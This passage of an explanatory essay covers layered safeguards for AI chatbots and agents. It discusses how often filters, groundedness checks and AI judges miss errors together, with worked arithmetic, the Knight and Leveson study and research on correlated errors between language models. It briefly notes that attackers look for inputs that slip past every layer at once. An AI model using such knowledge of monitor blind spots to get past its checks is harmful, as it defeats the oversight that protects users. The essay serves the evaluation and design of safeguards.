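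Failures that someone stopped are even less visible. The public knows about Alaska's imaginary law school only because the project team described it to a reporter. In Lacey, the retired judge found the authorities persuasive and came close to including them in an order, but looked them up first. A blocked answer normally leaves no public trace, so a filter that stopped 999 of 1,000 harmful answers could produce the same headline as a filter that let through the only harmful answer it checked.

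Measuring how often a system fails requires reviewing its ordinary conversations, because incident reports alone cannot supply an accuracy rate. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that the developers of Beagle Plus, a legal-information chatbot in British Columbia, had legal experts review more than 5,300 interactions. It also reports that accuracy rose from 70% to 90% when the developers switched to GPT-4o.

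## Whether using several layers shows that none works

Developers often use retrieval, temperature settings and output moderation together. This suggests that no single method prevents every failure, since one that did would make the others unnecessary. It doesn't show that each method is weak, because engineers add backups to reliable parts too, and these three methods mostly deal with different problems. When one layer does back up another, its value depends on how often both fail on the same cases. Checks built from language models fail on the same cases as the layer they support more often than chance would predict.

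### What follows from using several methods

The argument assumes that the methods all address the same problem. If they address different problems, a developer would need several even if each worked perfectly. A perfect toxicity filter would still pass a polite answer with the wrong refund deadline, so the developer would still want retrieval. Using several methods therefore shows only that no single method addresses every problem, or that developers believe none does.

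We know that none of the three remedies is perfect from their measured error rates, not from the fact that they are used together. With search, nearly a third of Claude's claims about medical guidelines still had a bad citation, and the best filters missed about 4% of plainly harmful answers.

A company can also have good reason to add a second filter when the first works well. Suppose a service produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that caught 99% of the harmful ones would beat the best results in the 2026 comparisons, but 10 would still reach users. If any of those could lead to a death, the company would have good reason to add a second filter, as it would if the first caught only half and let 500 through. An outsider who knows only that the company uses two filters therefore cannot tell how well the first one works.

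### Why reliable systems have backups

Safety engineers use several protections, an approach they call defence in depth, when they need a lower failure rate than any single protection can achieve. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast this with a "unitary model" of AI safety, in which researchers look for one extremely dependable technique. Dung and Mai give the example of nuclear plants, which need highly reliable normal operation but also surveillance and emergency plans, and people don't take the emergency plans as proof that the ordinary controls don't work.

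A calculation in the same paper compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together only one time in ten billion. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance of failure stays at 10%, ten times that of the single technique. The number of layers therefore is not enough to judge how safe a stack is, because its safety also depends on how much the layers' failures overlap.

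Layered protection is usually illustrated with James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens only where the holes line up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the same model in *International AI Safety Report 2026* and compare AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which prevents every infection but which together can reduce the risk substantially. They describe content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, and also conclude that several layers may be necessary because individual safeguards have limits. These findings are consistent, because a filter can prevent most of the harm it targets and still need a backup for the rest.

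### Three methods with mostly different jobs

Dung and Mai call safety techniques redundant when each is meant to be sufficient by itself. Retrieval, temperature settings and toxicity filters are mostly not redundant in this sense. Retrieval addresses missing knowledge, temperature settings address variation between runs, and toxicity filters address harmful text.

Suppose a shop's chatbot uses retrieval, a temperature setting and a toxicity filter, and it politely tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat when the limit is 30. Only retrieval had a real chance of preventing this error, by supplying the returns policy. A lower temperature would not have helped if the model ranked "60" first, and the toxicity filter would rightly have passed the answer.

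Multiplying error rates across the three methods would therefore be a mistake. If 10% of answers are false after retrieval and the toxicity filter misses 5% of harmful text, about 10% of answers are still false, and the product of the two rates, 0.5%, is not the rate of any failure.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI agents, describes its mitigations as complements that cannot replace one another, because each deals with a different failure. When layers address different failures, the presence of one is not evidence of how well another works.

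Some layers do catch failures that others miss. A groundedness check can catch an unsupported answer even though the model had the right documents, and an output filter can catch harmful text that the model should have refused to write.

Even a true backup can share a weakness with the layer it supports. If the shop's returns page is out of date, retrieval and the groundedness check both fail on that question every time, and a second check using the same page would fail too. A check against a different source, such as the rules in the shop's payment system, might catch the error. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, states the general principle that safeguards should rely on partly independent observations and models, so that one corrupted input does not defeat every layer.

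### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose 10% of a system's answers are wrong. Every answer goes through two checks, and the system blocks any answer that either check flags. Each check misses 20% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones.

The number of wrong answers that get past both depends on the correlation between the checks' misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the share of bad items that two checks both accept:

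joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same cases. With both miss rates at 0.2, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Wrong answers that reach users therefore make up 0.4% of all answers when ρ is 0, 1.2% when it is 0.5 and 2% when it is 1.

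False alarms also add up. A good answer gets through only if neither check flags it, so independent checks block about 9.8% of good answers (1 − 0.95²). The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers, 900 of them good, and assumes that false alarms are as strongly correlated as misses.

| | Wrong answers released | Good answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 0 |
| One check | 20 | 45 |
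| Two checks, independent | 4 | 88 |
| Two checks, correlation 0.5 | 12 | 66 |
| Two checks, identical failures | 20 | 45 |

The first check catches 80 wrong answers and blocks 45 good ones, or about one good answer for every two wrong ones. An independent second check catches only 16 more wrong answers and blocks 43 more good ones, or nearly three good answers for each wrong one. The second check is as accurate as the first, but far fewer wrong answers are left for it to find. At a correlation of 0.5, both of the second check's figures halve, so the ratio stays the same. A small added benefit is therefore poor evidence that a layer is weak. In the ablation, a plain instruction eliminated hallucination in two models, so the gate added to it had nothing left to catch in those models.

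Developers could also block an answer only when both independent checks flag it. This rule would block about 2 good answers but release 36 wrong ones, more than either check would release alone.

Two checks cannot both miss an error more often than the better one does. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of checks with error rates of 10% and 5%. These would fail together 0.5% of the time if they were independent and 5% of the time if their failures overlapped as much as possible, a tenfold difference with no change in the accuracy of either. Adding a check cannot let more errors through if the system only blocks flagged answers. A system that rewrites them could let more through, because rewriting can introduce errors.

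### How often separate safeguards fail together

Software engineering provides a classic test of independence. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system compares the results. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. Estimates of the method's reliability had assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

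In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. A version failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

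Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Judging from the paper's test statistic, only about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but gave wrong results once the computer rounded the numbers. The shared faults affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes.

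The same data show that a backup can still be very useful when its failures are correlated with those of the original. According to the published counts, the average program failed on about 702 cases in a million, while the average pair failed together on about 13. If the failures had been independent, that second figure would have been about 0.4. The average pair therefore failed together over 30 times as often as it would have under independence, but less than one-fiftieth as often as the average program failed. Some of the joint failures would also have been detectable, because two programs can fail on the same case with different wrong outputs.

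Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small application and did not mean that N-version programming never works. Supporters still disputed the experiment, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The use of students is an obvious weakness, though the program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer also had several faults that appeared in other programs.

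#### Shared errors among language models

Language models make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs.

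This matters when one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. However, the 60% and 42% figures cannot be used as ρ in the formula for two checks, because they measure how often two wrong models give the same wrong answer, not how often both are wrong on the same question.

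Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that correlation directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one statement entailed another, contradicted it or was neutral about it, which is also the task behind many groundedness checks. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

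effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 model judges and ρ = 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single model was more accurate than the majority vote.

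Some of this overlap may reflect debatable labels. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, and a third of the items came from those the annotators disagreed on most. When nine models reject a narrow human majority, they may share a reasonable reading of the sentence. Kohli's panel also decided by majority vote, unlike a filter that blocks an answer as soon as any check flags it, so the lack of improvement does not show that a second filter would catch nothing.

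#### Different vendors and different mechanisms

Choosing a checking model from a different company may help less than developers expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

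Under the formula, lowering the correlation has a limited effect. In the example with two checks, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the joint miss rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each check's miss rate from 20% to 15% would cut it to 6.8%. A more accurate second check can therefore be better than one whose misses are less correlated with the first's.

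Adding a layer that works by a different mechanism may matter more than adding one from a different vendor. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the agent actions they should have blocked. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When fixed rules were paired with one judge, the joint miss rate was close to what independence would predict.

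Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses by reasoning about how seven AI safety techniques work and which of seven conditions might defeat each one. They found that training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and training a strong model on a weaker model's labels share almost all of their weaknesses. All three depend on an answer being easier to judge than to produce, as do many output checks. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it concerns catastrophic risks from highly capable systems. It can suggest where to look for correlated failures in a chatbot, but it cannot show how large the correlation is.

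### Measuring what each layer adds

For a given system, a developer could settle the question by testing each layer while the others are running. The tests would measure how many more bad answers the layer keeps from users, how many good answers users lose because of it, and how much delay and computing expense it adds. They have to use the product's own questions, because error rates and correlations both change with the material.

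Checks that only pass or block an answer are the easiest to measure. The developer can run all of them on the same sample of ordinary conversations and record which answers each would block, without actually blocking any. People then label the answers as good or bad. They have to include answers that no check flagged in order to find errors that every check missed.

Retrieval, temperature and any check that triggers a rewrite or a new search change the answer itself. To measure the effect of one of these, the developer has to run the same questions again with it turned off, or at a different temperature, and grade the final answers after all the checks.

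Checks on AI answers currently fail often enough that testing their independence does not require an enormous sample. Among 1,000 labelled answers, the two checks in the example would let through about 4 wrong answers if they were independent and about 12 at a correlation of 0.5, a difference that most samples of that size would reveal. The problem is much harder for life-critical software, which must fail extremely rarely. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates.

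Harmful text is harder to measure than ordinary error. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one example, so the developer has to add test cases, which may not resemble real traffic. Ordinary conversations also provide little evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker searches for inputs that get past every layer at once.

Outsiders rarely have the data to make these measurements. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on how safeguards perform across real-world uses is limited and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

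Removing one layer at a time can also mislead. If two checks catch exactly the same wrong answers, removing either one changes nothing, so each appears worthless, even though removing both would let through 80 more wrong answers in every 1,000. The developer therefore also needs to compare each check alone with no checks. Here, that would show that either check is worth having but the second adds only expense.
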